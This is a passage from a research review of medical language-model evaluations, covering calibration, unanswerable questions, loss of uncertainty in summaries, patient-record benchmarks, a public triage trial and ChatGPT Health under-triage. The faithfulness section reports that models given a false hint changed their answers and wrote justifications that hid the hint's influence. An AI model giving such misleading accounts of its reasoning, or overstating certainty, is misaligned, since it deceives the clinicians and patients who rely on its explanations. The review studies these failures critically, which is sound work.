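| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
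| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

Gemini 2.5 was second in accuracy but fifth in calibration, because it was overconfident. The difference in calibration between Claude and GPT-5 is too small to distinguish from chance. Each calibration error in the table is an average over specialties with only 100 questions each, and at 90% accuracy even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of at least about 0.02 by chance.

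Calibration was best on skin questions (0.041) and worst on social and preventive medicine (0.141), where the models were consistently overconfident. Boie and colleagues did not control for difficulty, so the subject may not be the cause. Models may also use the scale differently. The prompt probably made the ratings less reliable, because it asked models to rate their "uncertainty" on a scale where 100 meant completely certain.

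If models' confidence scores were reliable, a hospital could have a doctor check every answer that scored below a chosen threshold. A higher threshold would catch more errors but also delay more correct answers, so the right threshold depends on how much harm an error would do.

### Questions without a right answer

Ordinary exam scoring doesn't penalise wrong guesses, so a model can't raise its score by admitting ignorance. In *Large Language Models lack essential metacognition for reliable medical reasoning*, Griot, Hemptinne and colleagues (2025) used MetaMedQA, the altered version of MedQA they built and mentioned earlier in this report, to test whether models can identify questions they can't answer. It includes the unanswerable questions and others whose correct option has been removed. All twelve models had serious trouble identifying such questions, and they gave confident answers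 even when the correct option was missing.

Those models are now old. *Medical LLM Metacognition Is Multidimensional* (2026) reports a new run from May 2026 on 1,373 questions with two OpenAI models:

| | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56.4% | 84.9% |
| Average confidence | 79.7% | 91.2% |
| Brier score | 0.318 | 0.112 |
| Expected calibration error | 0.276 | 0.062 |
| AUROC | 0.582 | 0.819 |
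| Missing options recognised | 19.1% | 67.8% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 25.9% | 56.2% |

By the Brier score, GPT-4.1 nano's confidence was less useful than answering "50%" every time, which would have scored 0.25. GPT-5.5's confidence was only moderately informative. Its score of 0.112 was slightly better than the 0.128 it would have received for stating its average accuracy, 84.9%, on every question.

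The comparison exaggerates the progress between generations, because GPT-4.1 nano is a small, cheap model and GPT-5.5 was a flagship. GPT-5.5 failed to recognise that the correct option was missing in about a third of such cases, and failed to recognise 44% of the unanswerable questions. Its average confidence in its wrong answers was still high. It has since been replaced, and its successors seem to have no published MetaMedQA scores.

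### Changing one's mind by the right amount

Doctors also have to adjust their confidence as facts arrive. Medical schools have tested this for decades with the script concordance test. An invented item might read:

> A 58-year-old man has sudden chest pain, and you are considering a heart attack. You then learn that the pain gets sharper when he breathes in. How does this change the likelihood of a heart attack?

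The scale runs from −2 (much less likely) through 0 (no change) to +2 (much more likely). Because no item has a single correct answer, a panel of experts answers each one too. The usual scoring gives a full point for the panel's most common choice and part of a point for any other choice a panel member made. If six of ten experts choose −1, three choose −2 and one chooses 0, then −1 earns 1 point, −2 earns 3/6 and 0 earns 1/6. Good doctors therefore lose some credit whenever they side with a minority, and a score of 68% does not mean that 68% of the answers were right.

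McCoy and colleagues (2025) assembled 750 of these items from ten collections, nine of them previously unreleased. An early version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, compared four models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists). The final version tested ten models. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists five of the scores:

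| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

On several of the exams, the models matched or outperformed the students, but they did not perform as well as senior residents or attending physicians. The models also ranked differently than on MedQA, where o1-preview was far ahead of the GPT-4 generation.

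The models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. Some of this could be a different use of the scale, since a model that answers −2 when the panel prefers −1 still has the direction right. Avoiding 0 is a more serious error because it means treating an irrelevant fact as evidence. It would also fit the premature narrowing that Rao and colleagues described.

PcMED Project suggests that training models to reason step by step may make them less flexible. The results give this mixed support at best, because o3 had that training and got the highest score.

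ER-Reason, a newer dataset described by Jiang and colleagues, applies the same idea to emergency department cases. Its 787 items, drawn from 194 physician-written cases, test both the direction and the size of each change in belief. Physicians made 2,555 judgments, or about three per item, which is a small panel for measuring fine differences of opinion.

### When "possible pneumonia" becomes "pneumonia"

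A model that rewrites a medical document has to preserve the doctor's uncertainty. "Possible pneumonia" may call for another scan, while "pneumonia" may lead straight to antibiotics. Du, Lu and Qu (2026) tested whether models keep such distinctions in *Possible or Definite?*.

Researchers took 1,200 extracts and reports from hospital records and used a rule-based program to find 9,184 findings with a word or phrase that marks their status as one of five levels: definitely absent ("no evidence of"), probable ("likely"), possible ("may represent"), indeterminate ("unclear") or under investigation ("rule out"). Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the open-weight gpt-oss-120b then summarised each document for another clinician and rewrote it for the patient. A second, careful prompt told the models to preserve uncertain statements.

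| Task and prompt | Findings kept | Kept findings with the original level | Kept findings stated as definite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient version, basic prompt | 33–48% | 34–39% | 43–45% |
| Patient version, careful prompt | 37–51% | 43–48% | 34–40% |
| Clinician summary, basic prompt | 50–55% | 43–46% | 38–42% |
| Clinician summary, careful prompt | 59–68% | 56–63% | 24–29% |

With the basic prompt, all three models preserved the original level of certainty in under half of the findings they kept. Almost all the errors made findings sound more certain, and the models added hedging to only 1% to 2% of findings. Summaries are often meant to leave findings out, but patients can't easily tell when a "might" has been removed.

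When asked, Gemini identified the correct level of certainty for 78.4% of 500 findings, though it often confused "probable" with "possible". Most of its trouble when rewriting therefore probably came from failing to preserve the wording rather than failing to understand it. A standard text-similarity measure gave about 82% under every condition, so it would not have revealed the problem.

The exact percentages may be unreliable. Two reviewers checked 891 of the program's extractions and judged 82% correct, so even a perfect rewrite might lose points. The scoring may also have missed hedges that the models worded in unfamiliar ways. About a third of the findings were plain negatives such as "no fracture", which test whether a model preserves a denial more than whether it preserves doubt. These problems could mean that the 63% in the best case greatly understates performance, but they are unlikely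 to fully explain results in the 30s.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. A model's explanation is generated text, like the answer itself, and may not be faithful, even though it may reassure a doctor who wants to check the answer.

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 MedQA questions. For each question:

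1. The model gave an answer and up to five reasoning steps. Each step had to quote the words in the question that it relied on.
2. The researchers replaced one quoted phrase in the question with "[REDACTED]".
3. The model answered the altered question. If its answer changed, the step counted as causal.
4. The researchers restored the phrase and repeated the test with the next step.

Only 10% to 12% of the reasoning steps changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the reasoning was added afterwards to justify the answer.

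One of their examples shows why that doesn't follow. A baby boy has recurrent bacterial infections, light skin, silver hair and large vacuoles in certain white blood cells, which together point to Chediak-Higashi syndrome. The researchers redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the model lost almost no information, because the next sentence still mentioned that he had been in hospital several times for bacterial infections.

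Even without such repetition, several clues can support the same diagnosis. If any two of three clues are enough, removing one never changes the answer, so the test finds no causal steps, even though removing two may change the diagnosis. A doctor who reasoned perfectly from all three clues would get the same test result. Afolabi and colleagues acknowledge that removing steps one at a time gives only a lower bound on how much the steps matter.

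A changed answer is also weak evidence that the model used its written reasoning. The test removes a fact from the question, not a step from the reasoning, so a changed answer shows that the model used the fact but not that it used the written step. Some answers may also change because the model's output varies between runs. On unaltered questions, Claude scored 86% in this experiment and 89% in another with a slightly different prompt.

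The paper's statement that removing steps helped more often than it harmed is misleading, because the removals made all three models less accurate on average. GPT-5 initially had 92 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Removals made 5% of the right answers wrong and 31% of the wrong answers right, so it lost about 4.6 correct answers and gained about 2.5.

In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), removing any single reasoning step changed the answer less than 2% of the time across 486 medical questions. Redundancy could also explain this result. The paper also checks whether writing out the reasoning improves accuracy. If it does, the reasoning as a whole contributes something, even when no single step is essential. Kimi K2.5 passes this check on MedQA, where it did much worse with its reasoning switched off.

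Other tests alter the model's written reasoning. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes cutting the reasoning short or inserting a mistake before the model answers. If a mistake that should have changed the answer doesn't, the model probably wasn't relying on the written reasoning.

Another experiment by Afolabi and colleagues gives stronger evidence of unfaithful explanations. They added a false hint to the question, such as "Hint: the correct answer is B."

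| Model | Accuracy without a hint | Accuracy with a false hint | Explanations that mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 89% | 20% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 0% |

It may be reasonable for a model to trust a user who claims to know the answer, but GPT-5 and Gemini then wrote medical justifications for the wrong option without mentioning the hint that had changed their answer. The search for mentions relied on set phrases and could have missed subtle ones, though hardly enough to alter the result. Claude was open about the hint, but it was just as inaccurate when it mentioned the hint as when it didn't. Patients are unlikely to supply an answer letter, but Epocrates' *ChatGPT under triages high risk emergencies in structured evaluation* reports that remarks playing down symptoms can also sway a model's triage advice.

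Lay readers may not notice differences in accuracy that physicians do. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate answers from GPT-5, Claude and Gemini to 30 health questions from Reddit. The physicians rated accuracy at 4.03 out of 5 for GPT-5, 3.65 for Claude and 3.49 for Gemini. The laypeople found all three about equally trustworthy.

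## Patient records, comparisons with physicians, and whether exam scores predict either

Almost every result so far comes from questions written for an exam, a benchmark or a website. Real patient records are messier, and researchers have rarely used them. Bedi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models*, sorted 519 studies from January 2022 to February 2024 and found that only 5% tested a model on data from real patient care. They sorted the studies mainly by title and abstract, so they may have missed a few that did.

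Newer reviews of single specialties found that a higher share of studies used patient records. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Ophthalmology*, from October 2025, counted 45 out of 187 studies (24%), and another 48 gave too little detail to tell. *Large Language Models in Infectious Diseases*, from February 2026, put the share at 32% of 31 studies. The share has probably grown since 2024, though these two specialties may not be typical. One obstacle is that privacy rules make hospitals reluctant to share records.

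### From Llama 2 to o1

In an early large test, *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models* (Hager, Jungmann and colleagues, 2024) used the records of 2,400 real patients with abdominal conditions to test models built on Llama 2. The models were less accurate than doctors, and they could change their diagnosis when the same information was presented in a different order. The study is now out of date, since Llama 2 was released in July 2023.

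In April 2026, *Science* published a study with nearly the opposite result. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, put OpenAI's o1-preview through five experiments on written cases and then tested its successor, o1, on emergency patients. These are the main results on written cases:

| Task | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
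| Listing the exact or a very close diagnosis, 70 journal cases | 88.6% | 72.9% | Not tested on this set |
| Perfect score for written reasoning, 20 teaching cases in four stages | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 (attending physicians), 16 of 72 (residents) |
| Deciding what to do next, five cases (median score) | 89% | 42% | 34%, or 41% with GPT-4's help |
| Diagnosis, six unpublished cases (median score) | 97% | 92% | 74%, or 76% with GPT-4's help |

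In the fifth experiment, 553 clinicians and the models estimated how likely a disease was before and after a test result. The clinicians' estimates varied far more than the models', and o1-preview was only modestly better than GPT-4.

The abstract slightly overstates the results when it says that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments. On the six unpublished cases, the model's estimated lead over physicians without GPT-4 was 20 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.4 to 40.9. The model also wasn't significantly better than physicians at listing the dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. The preprint had an even stronger title, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), but the journal version dropped "superhuman".

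Most of the physicians' scores came from earlier studies, so nobody graded those answers alongside o1-preview's. This matters most for the five management cases, where o1-preview scored more than twice as high as GPT-4. With so few cases, different graders could account for part of that improvement.

Memorisation is harder to rule out than the paper suggests. On the full set of 143 journal cases, o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of those published before its training cutoff and 73.5% of those published after. The difference was not significant, but working back from the percentages gives only 34 newer cases, too few to exclude a drop of 20 percentage points. The unpublished cases are better evidence against memorisation, though there were only six.

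### Seventy-six emergency patients

The emergency experiment used 76 randomly selected patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. At three points in each patient's care, o1 and two attending physicians read the text then in the record and listed possible diagnoses. Two other physicians graded the lists without knowing who or what had written them. This is how often each list contained the exact or a very close diagnosis:

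| Point in the patient's care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| Assessment by the emergency doctor | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The blinding worked well. One grader answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. But the two gave the same quality score only 54% of the time (kappa 0.51).

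At triage, o1 was right on 9 more patients than the first physician and 13 more than the second. By admission, its lead over the first physician had shrunk to two. The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages. But the two physicians differed from each other by seven patients at the second stage, so another pair might have done noticeably better or worse.

Listing diagnoses is only part of emergency care. Brodeur and colleagues point out that decisions there often centre on how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately. Gustavo Carneiro, an AI researcher quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, thought the press release was too optimistic because it described second opinions as emergency room decisions. Wei Xing, another expert quoted there, noted that the study did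 not analyse which patients the model got wrong. If the errors were concentrated among older people or those with unusual symptoms, a good average score would not show it.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the explanation is that o1 reasoned at length before answering, while Llama 2 did not. On the same 70 journal cases, o1-preview beat even GPT-4 by 16 points.

The tasks differed too. In one setting of Hager and colleagues' test, the model had to gather information itself, which models also had trouble doing in simulated interviews. In Boston, nurses and doctors had already questioned and examined the patients and recorded their findings. The o1 model then had to list possible diagnoses, and could get credit even if the correct one wasn't first.

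The two physicians in the study, like o1, had only the written notes, which helps explain why the model beat them. In an emergency department, a doctor can also see that a patient is grey and sweating, hear how breathless they are and look at the scan. The result is good evidence that o1 could give a useful second opinion from a chart, but weak evidence about whether it would do better than a doctor at the bedside.

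No one seems to have run both models on both tasks, so it is impossible to say how much each difference contributed.

### Choosing drugs and procedures from a record

Two other benchmarks test work with records more directly. In one of them, MedAgentBench, a model carries out tasks in a simulated electronic record system. *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* (Gong, Bang and colleagues, 2025) reports a success rate of 69.67%, with an interval that implies about 300 tasks. The paper's search ended in August 2025, so the model that earned that score is more than a year old.

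Ren, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Medical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, built MR-Bench from 1,000 hospital admissions in MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised records. They took 250 admissions from each of four periods, so that a model could not do well just by knowing the habits of one era. The benchmark has two tasks, each with eight options, of which several can be correct:

- **Medication.** The model sees the patient's diagnoses, procedures, history, allergies and part of the prescription list, and has to fill in what is missing. The wrong options favour drugs that interact badly with the right one.
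- **Procedures.** The model sees the diagnoses and history and has to pick the procedures that the patient had. The wrong options come from other patients.

| Model | Medication | Procedures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.4% | 73.8% | 64.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55.0% | 67.6% | 61.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.4% | 69.4% | 58.9% |
| GPT-4o | 36.3% | 64.9% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.3% | 41.6% | 28.5% |

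The scores vary widely, so MR-Bench is far from saturated, and newer models would probably score higher. It is unclear how good 64% is, because the study reports no physicians' scores. The answer key is whatever the hospital did, so a sensible alternative earns no credit, as in MentalHospital. But the model is given the diagnoses, and making them is often the hardest part of real care.

MIMIC-IV and the records that Hager and colleagues used also come from Beth Israel Deaconess, so all three sets of hospital records reflect one institution's patients and style of note-taking. A good result in Boston may not carry over to a rural clinic or to a hospital that writes its notes in another language.

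### Kenyan doctors and five models

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) is a Kenyan study that used vignettes rather than patient records. The vignettes came from thousands of scenarios that 145 nurses had written about their own kind of work. Fifty-one medical graduates wrote advice by hand. In July and August 2025, five models (GPT-4.1, o3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek-R1 and MedGemma) also answered a sample of 507 scenarios. Six Kenyan family physicians, working in pairs, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on 11 qualities without knowing their source.

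| Quality (5 is best) | Doctors | Range across the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy and expert knowledge | 2.76 | 4.25–4.73 |
| Few critical omissions | 2.58 | 4.16–4.68 |
| Low severity of possible harm | 3.16 | 4.29–4.68 |
| Low likelihood of harm | 3.68 | 4.54–4.81 |
| Little irrelevant content | 4.28 | 4.25–4.35 |

The models' lead is large, but they and the doctors were given different tasks. The doctors were asked to advise a nurse, who already knows a good deal. The models were asked to act as a professor of primary healthcare and to draw on local guidelines. The doctors' answers were typically 100 words long, while the models' ranged from a typical 377 words for DeepSeek-R1 to 1,015 for Gemini. Longer answers leave out less, so length explains part of the gap in omissions. Raters may also have been able to tell from such differences which answers came from a model.

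The raters also often disagreed. Kappa ranged from 0.07 to 0.55 for the doctors' answers and from −0.10 to 0.40 for the models'. Some of the low values probably reflect lopsided ratings, since nearly all the models' answers got a 4 or 5.

More than half of the doctors had less than a year's experience, which Mwaniki and colleagues say is typical of many Kenyan clinics. This makes the comparison more relevant to those clinics and less relevant to specialists. The gap in accuracy is too big to dismiss as a matter of style, but the study can't show that patients would do better if the nurse had asked a model, since a nurse with a queue of patients may not read a 1,000-word answer.

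### Matching exam questions to hospital notes

Giving a model an exam is easier than testing it on patient records or comparing it with physicians. If a model's MedQA score predicted how well it would do on real patients, hospitals could mostly rely on the exam. Alaa and colleagues tested whether the score predicts this as part of their argument for construct validity, the idea that a test should measure the ability it claims to measure.

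They took the correct answer to each MedQA question, which was a drug or a diagnosis, and looked up its standard medical code. They then searched a large hospital's records for ten progress notes in which the same drug or diagnosis appeared in the doctor's assessment and plan. A model answered both the exam question and the matching real cases. The main measure is

α = P(right on the real case | right on the exam question)

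α would be close to 1 if exam answers predicted performance on real cases perfectly, and would equal the model's overall accuracy on real cases if they had no predictive value. The table shows results for five of the seven models. The last column is not in the paper but follows from the other three, because overall accuracy on real cases averages over the cases that follow a right exam answer and those that follow a wrong one.

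| Model | Exam | Real cases | α (after a right exam answer) | After a wrong exam answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 0.45 | about 0.09 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 0.29 | about 0.26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61% | 37% | 0.49 | about 0.18 |
| Biomerge | 57% | 36% | 0.49 | about 0.19 |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 0.56 | about 0.39 |

For GPT-4, a right exam answer was almost useless for predicting whether the model would be right on real cases. Alaa and colleagues conclude that this is broadly true of all the models, since α was not much higher than overall accuracy, but the last column suggests otherwise. Biomerge was right on 49% of real cases after a right exam answer and on roughly 19% after a wrong one. That difference is useful, although some of it may arise because common drugs are easier to recognise in both settings.

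Exam scores were a poor predictor of how the models ranked on real cases. Llama 3 came sixth of seven on the exam and first on the real cases. Across all seven models, the rank correlation was about zero, where 1 would mean the same order on both tests. In the paper's text, GPT-4 ranks first on the exam, but in its table PMY MedLlama is ahead. Seven models are too few to settle whether exam scores predict performance on real cases, and three features of the experiment make its results hard to interpret.

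GPT-4 often gave no answer on the real notes, but the paper doesn't report how often. If GPT-4 had declined 40% of the cases and each counted as wrong, its 28% score would mean it was right on 47% of the cases it answered, about the same as Llama 3.

Matching by answer code is also crude, because it can pair an exam question with a note about an unrelated medical problem. For example, a question about treating a newly diagnosed underactive thyroid, with levothyroxine as the answer, could be matched to a note about a patient with pneumonia who has taken levothyroxine for years. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that a better measure of similarity might change the results.

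Finally, the exam offered answer options, but the real cases did not. Removing the options alone sharply reduced GPT-4's accuracy on Johri and colleagues' complete vignettes, which did not involve real patients. The lack of options could also explain much of the drop that Alaa and colleagues found.

### A correlation of 0.59

Kim and Yoon (2025), in *Questioning Our Questions*, collected 702 published evaluations of 85 models from 168 studies and compared the results with the models' scores on standard benchmarks. MedQA was the best predictor, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.59. Its correlation with other medical benchmarks was stronger, averaging 0.81.

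The paper describes the 702 evaluations as performance in "real-world clinical settings", but few of them were. Vignettes supplied 39%, quizzes 23% and board exams 16%, and two thirds of all the evaluations used multiple-choice questions. To a large extent, then, the 0.59 measures how well one exam predicts other exams. The correlation fell as the tasks became less like MedQA:

| What MedQA was predicting | Rank correlation |
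|---|---|
| Results on board exams | 0.76 |
| Results on clinical vignettes | 0.54 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 |
| Answering patients' questions | 0.52 |
| Overall management of a patient | 0.48 |
| Extracting information from clinical text | 0.28 |

Some of these figures rest on little data. Only seven tasks involved answering patients, and the average task compared fewer than four models. With three models and no ties, a rank correlation can take only four values: 1, 0.5, −0.5 and −1. About 42% of the medical benchmark scores were missing, and Kim and Yoon estimated them from the others.

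MR-Bench uses real patient records, so it allows a small check on whether exam scores predict performance on them. Ren and colleagues tested 19 open-weight models with fewer than 10 billion parameters on both MedQA and MR-Bench. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores, calculated from their published results, is about 0.53. MedQA scores therefore predicted performance on records to some extent, and better than the experiment by Alaa and colleagues would suggest.

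Some models were exceptions, though. MedGemma 4B scored 13.5 points higher than its base model on MedQA but 10 points lower on MR-Bench. Another medically tuned model, m1-7B, gained 14 points on the exam and lost about one on the records. Most models tuned from Llama improved on both, so medical tuning doesn't always have this effect. But training on exam-style questions can raise a model's exam score without improving the work the exam is supposed to represent, and a buyer can't tell from the exam score alone whether this has happened.

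A moderate correlation is also least useful for choosing among the current leading models, where buyers most need it, because those models' MedQA scores are too close together to predict anything. Kim and Yoon's models ranged from the first 7-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, which almost any sensible test would separate, and included none trained to reason at length.

### The gap between knowledge and practice

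In a review of 39 medical benchmarks, Gong and colleagues report that leading models score 84% to 90% on tests of knowledge but only 45% to 69% on tests of practice. They conclude that exam scores are misleading proxies for clinical readiness.

Subtracting one range from the other doesn't establish that conclusion, though it may well be right, because the percentages measure different things. The practice range runs roughly from 45.82% on DiagnosisArena, a test of diagnosis, to 69.67% on MedAgentBench, the share of computer tasks completed. HealthBench's 60% is the share of rubric points earned. The review calls all three figures success rates, and it gives HealthBench a margin of error that would be correct only if each of the 5,000 conversations were graded pass or fail.

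A rubric score also depends on the judge. Ren and colleagues graded the same answers to 500 HealthBench conversations twice. The model scored 24.7% with GPT-4.1 as the judge and 42.0% with the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. Changing the judge moved the score by 17 points, a large part of the gap that the review describes.

The ranges combine different models and levels of difficulty too, and Gong and colleagues acknowledge that the variety of measures made it impossible to pool the results. Their upper limit of 90% for knowledge is lower than the 96% for o1-preview that they cite in their introduction. (They also give the number of studies in the review by Bedi, Liu and colleagues as 761 instead of 519.)

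A model's lower score on tests of clinical practice than on exams doesn't mean that doctors would do better. That difference can't be used to compare the model with doctors unless doctors take both kinds of test. On HealthBench, physicians who wrote their own answers scored below the models. In the Boston study, physicians did worse than o1, even though o1 missed a third of the diagnoses at triage.

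Alaa and colleagues propose that hospitals test benchmarks without moving any patient records. Each hospital would run models on a public benchmark and on a matching task drawn from its own patients, then publish only how well the benchmark scores predicted performance on the task. Benchmarks that predicted well in many hospitals would deserve more trust, and a hospital could give the most weight to results from hospitals with similar patients.

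## Triage advice and trials with real users

Most medical tests of language models end when the model has written its answer. In real use, a person decides what to tell the model, reads the reply and chooses what to do next. Triage is a good way to test this whole process because it ends in a clear decision about how urgently a patient needs care and where they should get it. Under-triage means advising too little urgency, and over-triage means advising too much.

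### A trial with 1,298 members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help people make this decision. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about everyday health problems and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. In one scenario, a 20-year-old student suddenly gets a very severe headache at the cinema. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario.

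The researchers recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and randomly assigned each to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the web before answering) or a control group given no model. People in the control group could use whatever they normally would at home. Most used a search engine or went straight to a website they trusted, usually the National Health Service's. Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, choosing a level of care and naming the medical conditions behind their choice.

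The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with people using the models, which puts its rate somewhere between 40% and 50%. The control group was also more likely to name a dangerous condition.

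Having a model did not significantly change how often participants chose the right level of care. They chose correctly about 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing, and all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency. The models alone averaged only 56.3%, so even if every participant had described the case perfectly and followed the advice, many would still have chosen the wrong level of care.

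### Where the right answer got lost

The conversations show how often a relevant condition was present at each stage:

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer to the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Conversation with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first loss, about 26 points on average, occurred between the user and the model. The researchers read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 the user's first message left out some of the necessary information. In 7 of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. One participant with the gallstones scenario never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came.

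Two participants told GPT-4o about the student's terrible headache, stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to get emergency care. Bean and colleagues give this as an extreme example of inconsistency, but only the second participant mentioned that the headache had started suddenly, a classic sign of bleeding around the brain. That detail was some reason to give different advice, although the first participant's symptoms also needed urgent attention.

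The second loss, of at least 34 points, occurred between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant. Participants were hardly better at picking the right suggestions than chance.

The scoring may exaggerate both losses. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong conditions, so answers that named more conditions were more likely to count as correct. This probably favoured the models over participants, who usually named only one condition. The scoring can't explain why people with a model did worse than people with a search engine, because the same rule applied to both groups.

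### Why exams and simulated users missed the problem

The researchers tested whether an exam could have predicted these results by giving the models 236 MedQA questions about the same conditions. The models' accuracy on these questions was largely unrelated to how well people did with the models' help. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions for a scenario while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

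That makes sense, because an exam gives the model the important facts and scores the model's own choice. It doesn't test whether the model can get those facts from a worried person or make clear which of three suggestions matters most. The comparison is also rough because, for example, only six questions were about tinnitus, so one lucky guess could move that exam score by 17 percentage points.

The researchers also had GPT-4o play the participant in 300 conversations, using a prompt adapted from CRAFT-MD. Although these simulated users held a conversation as real people do, they did better than real people at both naming a relevant condition (60.7% of the time) and choosing the right level of care (57.3%). They also behaved too uniformly. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated users chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

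For choosing the level of care, scenarios that were hard for simulated users were only slightly more likely to be hard for people. For naming conditions, there was no relationship. A language model playing the user has read the scenario and probably passes on the important details and understands the reply, both of which real participants had trouble doing.

### Role play and old models

The participants were not ill. They were paid £2.25 to play patients from a written description, and had no pain or fear to make them concentrate. A real patient might try harder and would know where it hurts, but might also panic. The control group played patients too, so role play doesn't obviously explain why that group did better, but it does make the exact percentages a poor guide to what patients do at home.

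The age of the models is a bigger problem. GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were not trained to reason at length, and all three are now several generations old. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that an earlier study, probably this one, had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since fixed some of the problems. In June 2026, OpenAI said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the default model in free ChatGPT, did about as well as the company's frontier models on OpenAI's own health tests, according to Southern's *OpenAI Brings Improved Health Responses To Free ChatGPT* (2026).

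Better test scores don't show that newer models would help users more, because this trial found that test scores were a poor guide to what users achieved. Newer models might well reduce the first loss by asking better questions. The best models on KlinikeBench asked more than 80% of the must-ask questions, though only of simulated patients. We don't know whether people now understand and follow the answers better, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the trial with current models.

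UCSF CODEX's *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* draws on this work to advise patients not to use public language models for diagnosis or triage. The trial supports a narrower conclusion, that British adults in 2024 did no better with a chatbot than with a search engine or the NHS website. The result could differ in a place without a good public health website.

### ChatGPT Health and the missed emergencies

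OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, in January 2026. Within days, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues tested it on 60 vignettes (*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, 2026). According to the study log, the underlying model was a version of GPT-5 mini that reasons before answering.

The vignettes came from 30 scenarios, each written once with symptoms and history alone and once with measurements such as blood tests added. Every vignette had 16 versions, which varied the patient's race and gender, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether the message contained a remark that could sway the judgment, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. That made 960 responses. The doctors accepted either of two neighbouring levels of urgency for half of the vignettes and only one level for the other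 half.

The result that made the news was that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. This figure is correct, but it rests on only two scenarios:

| Emergency | Under-triaged, with measurements | Under-triaged, symptoms and history only |
|---|---|---|
| Worsening asthma | 13 of 16 | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes | 5 of 16 | 0 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection | 0 of 64 | 0 of 64 |

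The 52% is 33 of the 64 responses in the first two rows, and asthma accounts for 28 of the 33. The researchers added the four textbook emergencies in the last row after a reviewer questioned the small number of emergency cases. Including them would lower the rate to 17%. Neither percentage is a good estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, since both depend on which few emergencies the researchers chose.

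The asthma failure is still worrying. The patient had been wheezing for 12 hours despite using an inhaler four times, and a blood test showed rising carbon dioxide, a sign that someone with asthma may be tiring. ChatGPT Health identified the warning signs but treated the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring, and advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. It made this mistake in nearly every version of the case, so chance can't explain it.

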